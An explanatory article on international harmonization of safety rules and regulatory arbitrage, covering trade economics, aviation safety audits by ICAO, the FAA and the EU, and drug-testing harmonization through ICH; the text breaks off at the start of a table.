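# International harmonization and regulatory arbitrage in safety-regulated industries

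## Why one country's safety rules can put its own producers at a disadvantage

Governments regulate the safety of things such as aircraft, medicines, ships and factories mainly within their own territory, but the firms they regulate sell much more widely. A manufacturer in a country with strict rules may therefore compete for the same customers as one in a country with loose rules. Businesses have complained about this since governments passed the first major environmental laws in the 1970s.

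Governments can respond by harmonization, which means bringing the safety rules of several countries to a common standard through treaties, shared guidelines or copying. A less ambitious option is mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificates, inspections or test results instead of repeating them, though their rules may still differ. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main international trade treaties, leans towards harmonization. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* explains that its agreement on that subject strongly encourages members to base their rules on international standards, while recognising their right to protect health and safety.

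Firms can practise regulatory arbitrage by choosing where they produce, register or sell from so that weaker rules apply. If governments then weaken their rules, or decline to tighten them, to keep or attract business, they are in a race to the bottom. Decisions not to tighten rules are hard for researchers to study because they leave little evidence.

### From higher costs to lost sales

A safety rule may require a producer to buy equipment, work more slowly, give up a cheap ingredient or pay for tests before it can sell anything. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014) review the evidence on pollution rules in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*. They describe the conventional view that higher costs reduce productivity or profit, and can also reduce a regulated firm's market share when its competitors face different rules.

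The disadvantage depends on the rules being different. Suppose two factories in different countries each make a valve for $100, and a new safety rule adds $5 to the cost. If the rule applies to both factories, the price rises and some buyers do without a valve, but neither factory gains an advantage over the other. If it applies to only one, that factory can keep its price at $100 and earn $5 less on each valve, or charge $105 and lose customers to its rival.

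How many customers a producer loses depends on more than the rule. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, divided the usual argument into steps. A country's characteristics, income above all, shape its regulation; regulation raises production costs; costs affect trade and investment; and trade in turn affects incomes and pollution. If any step fails to hold, the prediction fails too. A factory with skilled workers and good suppliers nearby may pay the extra $5 and still be the cheapest place to make valves.

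The business economist Michael Porter argued more optimistically in 1991 that strict rules push firms into innovations they would otherwise have missed, and can leave them more competitive than before. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found good evidence that environmental rules induce innovation, but the innovations did not seem to raise firms' profits enough to cover the whole cost of complying. They also found that this cost had a negligible effect on where trade and investment went compared with factors such as market conditions and the quality of the local workforce, though they warned that the effect could grow if countries' rules drifted further apart.

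So the disadvantage is real in principle but usually small for the pollution rules that economists have studied most. It can still influence policy. In the early phases of its carbon dioxide permit market, the European Union gave industry generous free permits to make up for feared losses to foreign rivals. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that where this overcompensated firms, it amounted to a large subsidy for heavy industry. A rule that hurts producers can also benefit the country as a whole. By the estimates they cite, the health benefits of the United States' Clean Air Act were about a hundred times its employment costs.

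### When different rules are a good thing

A country can have looser rules without racing to the bottom. Taylor notes that a poorer country may accept more pollution because its people need the income more. In the basic model he describes, trade between such a country and a richer, stricter one leaves both better off. The worrying case is what economists call environmental dumping, where a government sets weaker rules than it would if it were not reacting strategically to other governments. Comparing two countries' rules is not enough to detect this, because it also requires a guess at what the government would otherwise have done.

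In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. A regulatory race occurs only if firms move in response to differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions held "only in rare circumstances". Much more often, political pressures within each jurisdiction produced a patchwork of rules, something like the sorting that the economist Charles Tiebout described, in which people settle where the local mix of taxes and services suits them. Where rules did converge, deliberate harmonization or imitation was a more common cause than a race.

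Firms sometimes want that convergence. In *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article about American states, Magnuson (2015) attributes part of it to corporations' demand for familiar rules and to the advantages of compatible rules. A company that sells in all fifty states may prefer one tolerable rule to a mix of a few lenient rules and many strict ones.

Defenders of regulatory competition argue that differing rules are useful. If one country requires a new braking system and its neighbour does not, regulators can compare accident figures after a few years to see whether the system was worth the money. A common rule removes that comparison. It may also be too lax, too costly, or written around the products of the firms that lobbied hardest for it. Every country that signed then has the same bad rule, and changing it takes the consent of all their governments.

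This argument seems partly right. It works best where the people at risk live under the government that sets the rule, since a bad choice then hurts that government's own citizens, who will complain. It works much less well when the harm crosses the border. A government that lets a factory pollute a neighbouring country's river collects the factory's taxes while the neighbour bears the damage, and experimenting with rules will not correct that. Even then, harmonization has drawbacks. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects that governments regulating artificial intelligence will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules, which may push them towards clubs of countries with similar interests.

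### A game between two governments

Suppose two governments must choose between strict and lax safety rules at the same time, and some of the harm from lax rules falls on the other country. The figures below are made up for illustration. Each shows what a government gets, given its own choice and the other's.

| Own choice | The other government is strict | The other government is lax |
|---|---|---|
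| Strict | 3 | 1 |
| Lax | 4 | 2 |

Each government gets a payoff of 3 if both set strict rules and 2 if both set lax ones, so both would prefer that everyone be strict. But if only one is strict, the lax government gets 4, because its producers take sales from their more strictly regulated rivals while its citizens enjoy some of the neighbour's extra safety. The strict government gets 1.

If the other government is strict, a government gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If the other is lax, it gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. Being lax is better either way, so both governments choose it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promising to be strict doesn't change it, because each government still does better by breaking the promise.

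Suppose next that a strict government refuses market access to producers from a lax country, and that this reduces the lax government's payoff by 2, from 4 to 2. A government with a strict neighbour now does better by being strict, which yields 3. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. The payoffs against a lax neighbour don't change, because a lax government refuses nobody, so being lax still yields 2 and being strict yields 1.

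The game now has two stable outcomes, one with both governments strict and one with both lax. Refusing access can sustain an agreement but does not start one, because two governments that begin lax will stay lax unless each believes the other is likely enough to tighten. With these numbers, that probability must be above one half. If the lax government can retaliate and reduce the strict one's payoff by 1, the required probability rises to two thirds.

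However, this lesson depends on both governments choosing at the same time. If one government can tighten first, stick to it and accept a payoff of 1 for a while, the other should follow, since following now gives it 3 instead of 2. Governments of large markets are the obvious candidates to move first. The payoffs also leave out rivalry, in which one government counts the other's loss as its own gain.

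Economists have worked out the version with many countries. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, modelled countries that put tariffs on any country that does not help to supply a shared benefit such as a stable climate, and assumed that the excluded countries hit back. Let there be N countries, let g be what a country gains by not contributing, and let t be what it gains from open trade with one partner compared with a tariff war. Linking trade to contributions helps only if t(N − 1) is larger than g; otherwise the prisoner's dilemma remains. If it is larger, a country does better by joining only once the number of others that have joined exceeds

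(N − 1)/2 + g/(2t).

The first term alone is half the number of other countries, so a government that has no idea what the others will do, and gives each an even chance of joining, will find it safer to stay out.

Barrett and Dannenberg then tried this on students at two German universities, in groups of five playing 25 rounds for money. The students handed in red or black cards and never saw the words "trade" or "public good". In some groups, a single vote was enough to switch everyone to the linked game. When trade was valuable (t = 3, with g = 3 throughout), a player earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did too. Of the 20 groups, 19 tried the linked game; 15 of those coordinated very successfully and four failed. When trade was worth less (t = 1), contributing earned a player more only if all four others did too. All 20 groups tried the linked game, but fewer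 than half succeeded.

Other groups needed a majority to switch, three votes in the high-value game and four in the low-value one, and everyone who voted for the switch had to contribute. With valuable trade, 19 of 20 groups switched at some point, and almost all of them coordinated very well. With less valuable trade, three quarters switched and succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that the binding vote more or less guaranteed success once it passed, so the real test was whether enough players would vote for it. The players were also students in a card game, who didn't have to placate an angry industry as ministers might.

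A treaty can imitate the binding vote with a minimum participation clause, which imposes no obligations until enough countries have signed. In an earlier model, Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, showed that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause might sustain full cooperation without any country having to restrict trade. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade in ozone-destroying chemicals between members and non-members, and it required a minimum number of participants before it took effect. However, Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, let countries differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer, and found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending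 on how much the countries differed.

### What an official can check at the border

The game so far is based on the assumption that a strict government can tell which goods to refuse. Letting in foreign producers only if they or their governments meet a safety standard is called conditional market access, and it is harder to operate for some kinds of rules than for others.

A product rule, such as a limit on car exhaust emissions, governs the thing sold, so officials can test an imported car for compliance. According to the WTO (2017), an import that fails a mandatory rule may not be sold. Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out that a policy on car emissions affects domestic and foreign makers equally, so the home industry is at no disadvantage in its own market. It may be at a disadvantage abroad, depending on whether it builds the same car for every market or a cheaper one for export.

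A process rule governs how producers make a product, and nobody can check compliance by examining the product. The standard example is tuna fishing in the eastern tropical Pacific, where yellowfin tuna often swim beneath schools of dolphins and nets that close around the tuna drown dolphins too. American law restricted this practice for American boats. A tin of imported tuna doesn't show how many dolphins died, so the United States assessed foreign governments' regulation instead. According to the 1991 report of a dispute panel under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, each country whose fleet fished there had to prove to the American authorities that its overall regulatory regime met the standard. Airline regulators do something similar when they make landing rights depend on audits of foreign governments.

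Mexico could not show that it met American dolphin-protection standards, lost access to the US tuna market, and complained. The embargo also covered countries that merely handled Mexican tuna on its way to the United States, including Italy, Japan and Costa Rica, because the fish could otherwise have entered through them. The GATT panel sided with Mexico. According to the WTO's summary, it reasoned that if the ban stood, any country could shut out imports merely because the exporter had different environmental, health or social policies, and protectionists would take advantage. That fear had some basis. Venezuela told the panel that nearly the whole American fleet had already moved to the southwest Pacific, so the dolphin limits now applied almost entirely to foreign fleets.

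GATT members never adopted the panel's report, and the law has since become more permissive of process rules. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body heard a case about a US rule that allowed shrimp imports only from countries that protected sea turtles about as well as the United States did. The judges accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade, but the United States lost because it had given Caribbean countries money, technical help and extra time that it did not give to the four Asian countries that complained. Process rules remain contentious. IISD's *PPMs Are Back* describes how Indonesia and Malaysia took the European Union to the WTO over biofuel rules that affect palm oil.

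### Ways round the rule

A firm that does not want to comply can move production to a country with weaker rules. This gets around a process rule, which governs how goods are made, unless the stricter country also refuses the imports, but it does little against a product rule, which the goods must still meet on arrival. If the rule depends on where a firm is registered, the firm can change its legal registration without moving its operations. American customs law, for example, treated fish as coming from the country where the boat was registered, so a boat could change the official origin of its catch by changing its flag. A foreign firm can also supply customers from abroad, for instance over the internet, so that no physical goods pass through customs.

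A government can stop any of this only if it has a control point, meaning a place or firm that the activity must pass through, such as a port, an airport or a payment processor. A shipowner can choose any flag, but the ship still has to dock somewhere. A website doesn't pass through a port, but its operator usually needs a payment processor to get paid.

Exemptions are a fourth gap. Governments often exempt their own armed forces and security services from the rules they write, so a firm that supplies these customers can avoid the rules without leaving the country.

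## Civil aviation: audits of governments and refusal of landing rights

Governments can refuse to let foreign airlines land, and aviation regulators have used this power to spread a common set of safety standards. An international body writes the standards and checks whether governments apply them, but it can't punish those that don't. Most of the pressure to comply comes from the United States and the European Union, which restrict airlines from countries that supervise their airlines poorly.

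### A common minimum

Governments agreed the basic rules in the Chicago Convention of 1944. In Article 1, they recognise that every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, no airline may run a scheduled international service into another member's territory without that government's permission.

The Convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Under Article 37, ICAO adopts standards for matters such as pilot licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, and publishes them as annexes to the Convention. A government that finds a standard impracticable can decline to follow it, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO of the difference. The Convention applies only to civil aircraft, which excludes military, customs and police aircraft.

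Article 33, quoted in full by the aviation training company Sassofia, provides for mutual recognition. Governments must accept the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements are at least as strict as the ICAO minimum. Without such a rule, an aircraft flying from Nairobi to Paris by way of Cairo might need approval from three regulators. Under this condition, a government that opts out of a standard saves the cost of meeting it, but other governments may then stop accepting its certificates.

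Countries deciding whether to admit a foreign airline first need to know whether the minimum standards have been met, and most of what keeps an airline safe can't be seen at the airport. An inspector can check a parked aircraft's tyres and paperwork, but not whether the airline's mechanics were properly trained or whether anyone in its home country checked on them last year. Training and oversight are governed by process rules, and the obvious way to check compliance is to visit the government that is supposed to enforce them.

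### How ICAO audits governments

ICAO began its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999. Its auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a government's supervision:

1. a basic aviation law
2. detailed operating regulations
3. an aviation authority with adequate staff and money
4. qualified technical personnel
5. technical guidance and tools for those personnel
6. licensing and certification of airlines, crew and others before they operate
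7. continuing surveillance of those who hold licences and certificates
8. a process for resolving safety problems, including enforcement

Roughly, a government needs the first five to be able to supervise its airlines, and the last three are the supervision itself.

The auditors work from a list of questions, which numbered 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* defines a country's score as the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Every question has the same weight in this overall score, so a gap in the wording of a regulation can lower it as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions with the greatest bearing on operational safety.

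The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. Among the 159 states whose results ICAO compared, it rose from 62.47% to 68.67% over the ten years to the end of 2024, but a paper for ICAO's 2025 assembly gives the end-2024 average as 67.71%. The averages do not show the large difference between having laws and enforcing them. These are ICAO's scores for the first and last of the eight elements.

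| Region | Aviation law, 2014 | Aviation law, 2024 | Resolving safety problems, 2014 | Resolving safety problems, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 73.9% | 78.3% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 78.9% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 80.1% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 58.8% | 73.5% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| Western and Central Africa | 67.9% | 82.6% | 28.5% | 35.7% |

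Western and Central Africa now scores nearly as well as Europe on aviation law but about half as well on resolving safety problems. This is roughly what one would expect if governments made the cheapest changes first. A parliament can pass a model aviation law in one session, but an inspectorate has to pay salaries every year and compete for engineers and pilots with the airlines it inspects.

A country's audit score can change a lot in a few years. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. Oman ranked 133rd in 2020 with 60.47% and later reached fifth place with 95.95%, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. When ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before it, 50 scores had risen, by an average of about 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of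 about 15.

ICAO's strongest response to a bad audit result is to declare a "significant safety concern", which its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* describes as an urgent deficiency that poses an immediate risk. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns remained unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025). One dated from 2018. ICAO can publish its findings, and anyone can compare countries in its online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, but it can't fine these governments or ground their airlines.

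Governments can also ask ICAO to postpone an audit. They secured ten postponements of audits and related activities in 2022–2024, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports seven more in 2025. ICAO carried out only 15 safety audits that year. At that rate it would need about 13 years to visit every member once, so some published scores are based on audits done many years ago. Serkan Simitcioglu, who recently took over ICAO's monitoring work, told the newsletter that there was a clear need to explore time limits on old results. The backlog of unresolved deficiencies also grew in 2025, when auditors recorded 2,862 new ones and closed 985.

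### The American programme

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The crash drew attention to how little the American authorities knew about the supervision of foreign airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began developing a way to assess that supervision in mid-1991 and formally set up the International Aviation Safety Assessment programme in August 1992. The United States, which had a large aviation market, did this without waiting for international agreement, seven years before ICAO's universal audits.

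The FAA assesses whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards, which they accepted by joining the Convention, not whether they follow American rules. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* sets out the legal basis, which consists of the permission required by Article 6 of the Convention and a safety clause in the US model air services agreement. Under that clause, either government may limit or suspend the other's airlines if standards have slipped and consultation has not fixed the problem within a reasonable time. If the danger is immediate, it may act without consulting first.

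The process starts when a foreign airline applies to the US Department of Transportation for permission to fly to the United States or to share codes with an American airline, which means that one airline sells seats under its own flight number on the other's aircraft. The department asks the FAA about the airline's home regulator. The FAA usually sends a small team, including an inspector and a lawyer, for about a week. They use a checklist built on the same eight elements as ICAO's, but the result is a pass or a fail. A country is in Category 1 if it meets the standard on all eight elements and in Category 2 otherwise.

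Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US flights, under closer FAA surveillance, but may not add to them or change them. Airlines with no US flights may not start any. American airlines may not put their codes on a Category 2 country's flights. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* allows one exception. An airline can offer new services with aircraft wet-leased (hired, normally with crew) from an American airline or a Category 1 carrier that is already authorised to fly to the United States. The airline then pays a competitor to carry its passengers, and a regulator the FAA trusts oversees the flights.

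A freeze is a milder penalty than a ban, which probably makes the threat easier to carry out. It strands no ticket holders, so imposing it causes the American government little trouble. The harm to an airline that wants to grow increases every year. The FAA rates countries rather than airlines, so it punishes good and bad airlines alike. This is unfair to well-run airlines, but it gives them a reason to lobby their own governments for better supervision, whereas companies more often lobby for less.

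Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022) summarises several changes the FAA made to the programme in September 2022. The most important is that the FAA now freezes a country's direct flights and code-shares at their current level once it notifies the government of concerns from its risk analysis, before it has finished the reassessment. It also stops accepting that regulator's approvals under any bilateral safety agreement. As a result, delay, which used to favour the government under review, now costs that government's airlines money.

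Other changes gave foreign regulators more help and limited which countries the FAA rates. The FAA may now raise concerns informally with a Category 1 country before taking formal action. After a downgrade, it provides a plan of corrections and meets the regulator to set deadlines. It no longer assesses an unrated country until one of that country's airlines applies for permission to serve the US. It also removes a country from the list after two years without US flights or code-shares, instead of four, because an old Category 1 rating could give travellers a false sense of safety.

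### India's downgrade

India, for example, had years of warning before the FAA downgraded it to Category 2 on 31 January 2014. The lawyers Huttler, Mullick and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, trace the downgrade to an FAA assessment in 2009, which found too few qualified inspectors. India avoided Category 2 then by announcing that it would recruit many more. Several of the posts stayed empty, and the regulator made up the shortfall with inspectors on loan from the airlines, who were unlikely to be objective about their employers. ICAO audited India in 2012 and found several weaknesses. When the FAA returned in September and December 2013, its main concern was still the shortage of full-time flight inspectors in a fast-growing industry.

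United and American quickly ended their code-shares with Jet Airways, a large private Indian carrier. Air India could not put its new Boeing aircraft on its New York, Newark and Chicago routes, and Jet Airways had to shelve plans to rebuild its North American network. Younger airlines such as IndiGo and SpiceJet could not start American services. Singapore, which had no part in the FAA's decision, stepped up its inspections of Indian aircraft on the ground. Huttler and colleagues also expected Indian airlines to pay more for insurance and leasing, but gave no figures.

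Losing business in 2014 led India to hire the inspectors it had only promised to recruit when threatened in 2009, and the FAA restored its Category 1 rating in April 2015. This is only one country, but the sequence fits the idea that pressure works when it causes financial loss.

Fourteen months was fast compared with other recoveries. Huttler and colleagues note that Israel needed four years to regain its rating, and that Indonesia and the Philippines were still in Category 2 more than five years after their downgrades. A country can also lose its rating again after regaining it. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2010 for shortcomings in expertise, training, record-keeping and inspections, restored its rating, and downgraded it again in May 2021, as OPSGROUP, a network for people who run international flights, reported at the time. The Category 2 list then also included Bangladesh, Ghana, Malaysia,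 Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela. Mexico did not return to Category 1 until September 2023.

### The European list

The European Union started its Air Safety List in 2006. The European Commission decides which airlines to list, with advice from a committee of national experts, and it can list a single airline or every airline a country has certified. A listed airline may not fly to the EU or over it (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*). The Commission can also list airlines that have never flown to Europe, to warn travellers who might board one elsewhere.

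After the June 2026 update, the list had 154 banned airlines. According to the Commission's press release, reprinted in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 126 of them were banned because 16 governments did not supervise their airlines properly. Most EU bans therefore rest on a judgement about a government, as the American ones do. But the EU can also ban individual airlines, which is useful when the problem lies mainly with the airline. AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024) reported that the Commission banned Air Tanzania in December 2024 after the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, identified safety concerns. The airline was also refused the separate authorisation that foreign carriers need to fly to the EU.

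Europe's penalty is harsher than the American freeze, because a listed airline loses its existing flights. For airlines that don't fly to Europe, the harm is to their reputation. In a survey that the Commission cites, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. Respondents may act differently when the listed airline is the cheap one, and only half of them had heard of the list.

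Kyrgyzstan was on the EU Air Safety List for the list's first 20 years. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) announced that all Kyrgyz airlines had been removed from the list in June 2026, in recognition of the country's progress in overseeing aviation safety. According to ch-aviation, the Kyrgyz authority had suspended the operating certificates of five airlines as part of the effort to end the ban, which left seven. Reducing the number of airlines may be the most practical way for a small inspectorate to oversee them properly. If the ban brought about this progress, it took 20 years to do so, and was therefore not a strong penalty for Kyrgyzstan.

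### Whether any of this prevents accidents

Flying has become much safer since these programmes began. ICAO counted 4 fatal accidents among about 38 million scheduled commercial flights in 2025, down from 10 the year before, although deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. ICAO argues that its audits contributed to the long-term improvement. It estimated how many fatal accidents there would have been if the rate had stayed at its 1975–1999 low, and found that this estimate rose with traffic while the actual number fell.

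This comparison can't isolate the effect of the audits, because aircraft and cockpit warning systems improved over the same years, and ICAO itself lists technology among the other causes. Scores rose by an average of 4.94 points between one audit and the next, which ICAO takes as a sign that the programme works, but almost every country is in the programme, so there is no unaudited group for comparison. The scores also measure answers to the auditors' questions, and better answers may not mean safer flights. The FAA claims "tangible improvements" in supervision around the world but doesn't quantify them.

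Even a careful study would struggle, because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose a country's airlines make 100,000 departures a year. At the 2024 world rate of 0.27 fatal accidents per million departures, they would have one about every 37 years. At ten times that rate, they would have one about every four years, and even then a downgrade as short as India's could easily pass without one. Researchers would have to pool data from many countries over decades, or count something more common than fatal accidents, such as inspection failures.

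The effect on traffic should be easier to measure. One could compare a downgraded country's flights to the United States with the same airlines' flights to other places, before and after the downgrade. The figures from ICAO, the FAA and the Commission don't include this comparison, nor do they isolate the effect of an audit, a downgrade or a ban on accidents. In these cases, governments did change the things the auditors complained about. India hired inspectors, and Kyrgyzstan suspended airlines. This probably made flying somewhat safer, but how much safer is unknown.

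### Where the pressure does not reach

Refusing landing rights has no direct effect on an airline that never asks for them. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines serve the American market or want to. OPSGROUP points out that the FAA's list did not include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, despite the country's poor reputation for air safety. Domestic passengers benefit if their government hires better inspectors to protect its international airlines, since the same authority usually supervises both kinds of flight. If the country has no international airline worth protecting, domestic passengers have only ICAO's audits, which carry no penalty, and the EU's warning list, which is aimed mostly at European travellers.

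Some governments want to comply but can't afford to. A country with three airlines needs much of the same expertise as a country with thirty. ICAO found that a third of its members have trouble even keeping their aviation laws and regulations up to date, partly because they lack qualified staff. Refusing their airlines access doesn't provide those staff, and it may hold back a growing industry whose revenue could have paid for them.

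States can share inspectors by delegating supervision to a regional body, such as the East African Community's. ICAO allows this, though each state remains responsible for the result. ICAO has begun to assess these bodies so that governments can judge how far to rely on them, but the assessments are voluntary and the regional body has to pay for them. ICAO completed the first assessment under the current scheme, of the East African body, in October 2024 and is now planning a simpler fee structure.

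A Category 2 rating also raises the suspicion of protectionism, because it stops a foreign airline from adding flights but leaves American airlines free to add them on the same routes. Several features of the programme make abuse harder. The standards are ICAO's, which puts the United States in a better position than when it banned Mexican tuna under its own dolphin law. The checklist is public. ICAO's separate audits allow a check on the FAA's judgement, and in India's case both found the government's supervision lacking. American airlines also lose when their code-shares end. Even so, the FAA has a good deal of discretion over which countries it reassesses and when.

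The suspicion of political motives is stronger when two governments are already in conflict. In April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Commission added 21 Russian airlines to its list of banned carriers. Russia had been letting them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates of airworthiness. The EU transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, insisted that the decision was technical and not another sanction. The safety problem was real, and ICAO later counted Russia among the countries with unresolved significant safety concerns. But the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines in February, so the listing had little further effect on them. A government that has lost access for political reasons can't win it back by hiring inspectors, so the threat of refusal gives it no reason to hire them.

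### When the trusted regulator is wrong

These programmes mostly involve rich countries checking on poorer ones. The main regulators have relied on trust in dealing with one another. When a manufacturer designs a new airliner, its home regulator examines and certifies the design. Other regulators then validate that certificate, concentrating on points of special interest to them and accepting most of the original work without repeating it. This saves a lot of time, but if the first regulator misses something, the others will probably miss it too.

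The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after that sensor sent the software false readings, and on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

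Regulators normally wait for the country that certified a design to decide whether to ground it, but China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying that it had no basis for doing so. The FAA followed on 13 March. The other large regulators then declined to rely on the FAA's judgment that Boeing had fixed the problem. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. EASA carried out its own review and test flights, and cleared it in January 2021 with some conditions that differed from the FAA's. Canada also set extra requirements. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the 737 MAX again until January 2023. Relations between Beijing and Washington were poor, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of that delay was about engineering.

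The duplicated work was expensive, but it was possible because each government had kept control of its own airspace when it agreed to rely on the FAA, and because EASA, Canada and China employ enough engineers to examine an airliner themselves. Most of ICAO's 193 members do not have enough engineers to do this. They can ground an aircraft within hours, but they have to choose whose judgement to trust when deciding whether to let it fly again.

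## Medicines: common rules for drug testing

Medicine regulators have a stronger control point than aviation regulators because a company must submit its test results and get approval before it can sell a drug. As with limits on car emissions, this requirement binds foreign and domestic sellers alike, so unfair foreign competition was a smaller problem than repeated testing. Each authority wanted somewhat different evidence, so a company that sold in several countries had to repeat tests on animals and people.

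The drug regulators and industry associations of the United States, Europe and Japan founded a joint conference in April 1990 to reduce this repetition. The conference, now called the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), writes most of the common rules for testing new medicines. It can't fine or exclude a company that ignores them, and it has no sanction equivalent to refusing an airline landing rights.

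### Tests done twice

ICH's 30th anniversary publication describes stability data, which show how long a medicine keeps in storage, as the most urgent topic in 1990. Companies had to run separate stability studies for each market. Requirements for long-term animal studies also differed. Spindler and Van Cauteren report in *Duration of Acute and Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted at least twelve months of dosing in a non-rodent species, usually dogs or monkeys, while Europe and Japan accepted six. Companies often ran both studies, partly duplicating the work.

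Differing test requirements could also harm patients. In a talk summarised in *Regulatory science*, Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's medicines agency warned that they take up time and can cause a "drug lag", in which a medicine reaches one country's patients well after another's.

Mutual recognition would have removed more of the duplication, since one approval could have covered all three markets. But each regulator would have had to trust the others' decisions about which drugs were safe enough. ICH's founders chose to agree on the tests and let each regulator make its own decisions, so the FDA can still reject a drug that Europe approves on the same evidence.

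### From draft to national practice

Any member or observer of ICH can propose a topic. If the Assembly, which includes all the members, accepts it, a working group of experts from regulators and industry takes the guideline through five steps:

1. The experts write a draft and agree on it among themselves.
2. All members, including the industry associations, seek consensus on the technical content, and the regulators then adopt it as a draft for consultation.
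3. Each regulator asks for comments in its own country or region, and the experts revise the text.
4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into practice at home.

Industry has no vote on the final text, which is a fairly recent change. ICH strengthened the regulators' role in 2012, and in 2015 it became an association under Swiss law with an Assembly open to regulators from elsewhere. Around the same time, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, it stopped industry members from chairing working groups.

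Companies still have plenty of influence before the vote. A working group's rapporteur, who leads the scientific discussion, can come from industry, while a separate regulatory chair manages procedure and deadlines. In the group that revised the cancer-testing guideline, the former rapporteur, Frank Sistare, represented the American drug industry association, and the regulatory chair, Jan Willem van der Laan, came from the Dutch medicines agency. ICH probably couldn't write these guidelines without industry scientists, who run most of the tests, but their involvement means that companies that would save money by dropping a test help decide whether to keep it.

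Public consultation doesn't always provide much of a check. When the FDA published the draft guideline on long-term animal studies in November 1997, few patients probably knew that the length of dog studies was under discussion. The agency received no comments, according to its *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999).

The finished guidelines are not legally binding, and a company may use another method if it can justify it. *Global harmonization through public-private partnership* (Dagron, 2019) argues that ICH is a good example of how non-binding documents can shape regulation in practice. A company that follows the guideline knows roughly what the regulator will accept, while one that departs from it risks having to repeat a study that took years.

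Regulators that want to join ICH must first implement three guidelines, on drug stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials. They then have five years to adopt five more, mainly on reporting side effects and the format of applications. ICH also hired an outside centre to ask regulators and about 30 companies whether members followed the guidelines. Regulators and companies mostly agreed on how far each authority had got in adopting them. Their answers don't show whether patients are safer.

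Since the reform, membership has grown from 8 members and 2 observers in 2015 to 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026). Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2025). China's regulator and the FDA are both members.

### One dossier for several regulators

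ICH's most practical achievement may be the Common Technical Document, a standard format for drug applications agreed in 2000. Regulators used to want the same information arranged in different ways, and an application could run to hundreds of thousands of pages. The format has five modules. The first holds local forms and proposed labels, and differs by region. The second contains summaries, the third covers the drug's quality and manufacture, the fourth covers animal and laboratory studies, and the fifth covers clinical trials. Companies can write the last four largely once and submit them everywhere. An electronic version followed in 2003.

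The common format spread beyond ICH's members through trade deals. *Analyzing the impact of trade and investment agreements on pharmaceutical policy* describes clauses in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, its successor and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that require governments to review applications in a format consistent with the ICH dossier.

A shared format doesn't lower anybody's safety standard. The arguments about ICH concern what goes into the fourth and fifth modules.

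### Whether the common tests were stricter

The table shows how four important requirements changed in the founding regions. The last column describes how much companies have to do, not how well patients are protected.

| Requirement | Where | Before | Agreed through ICH | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
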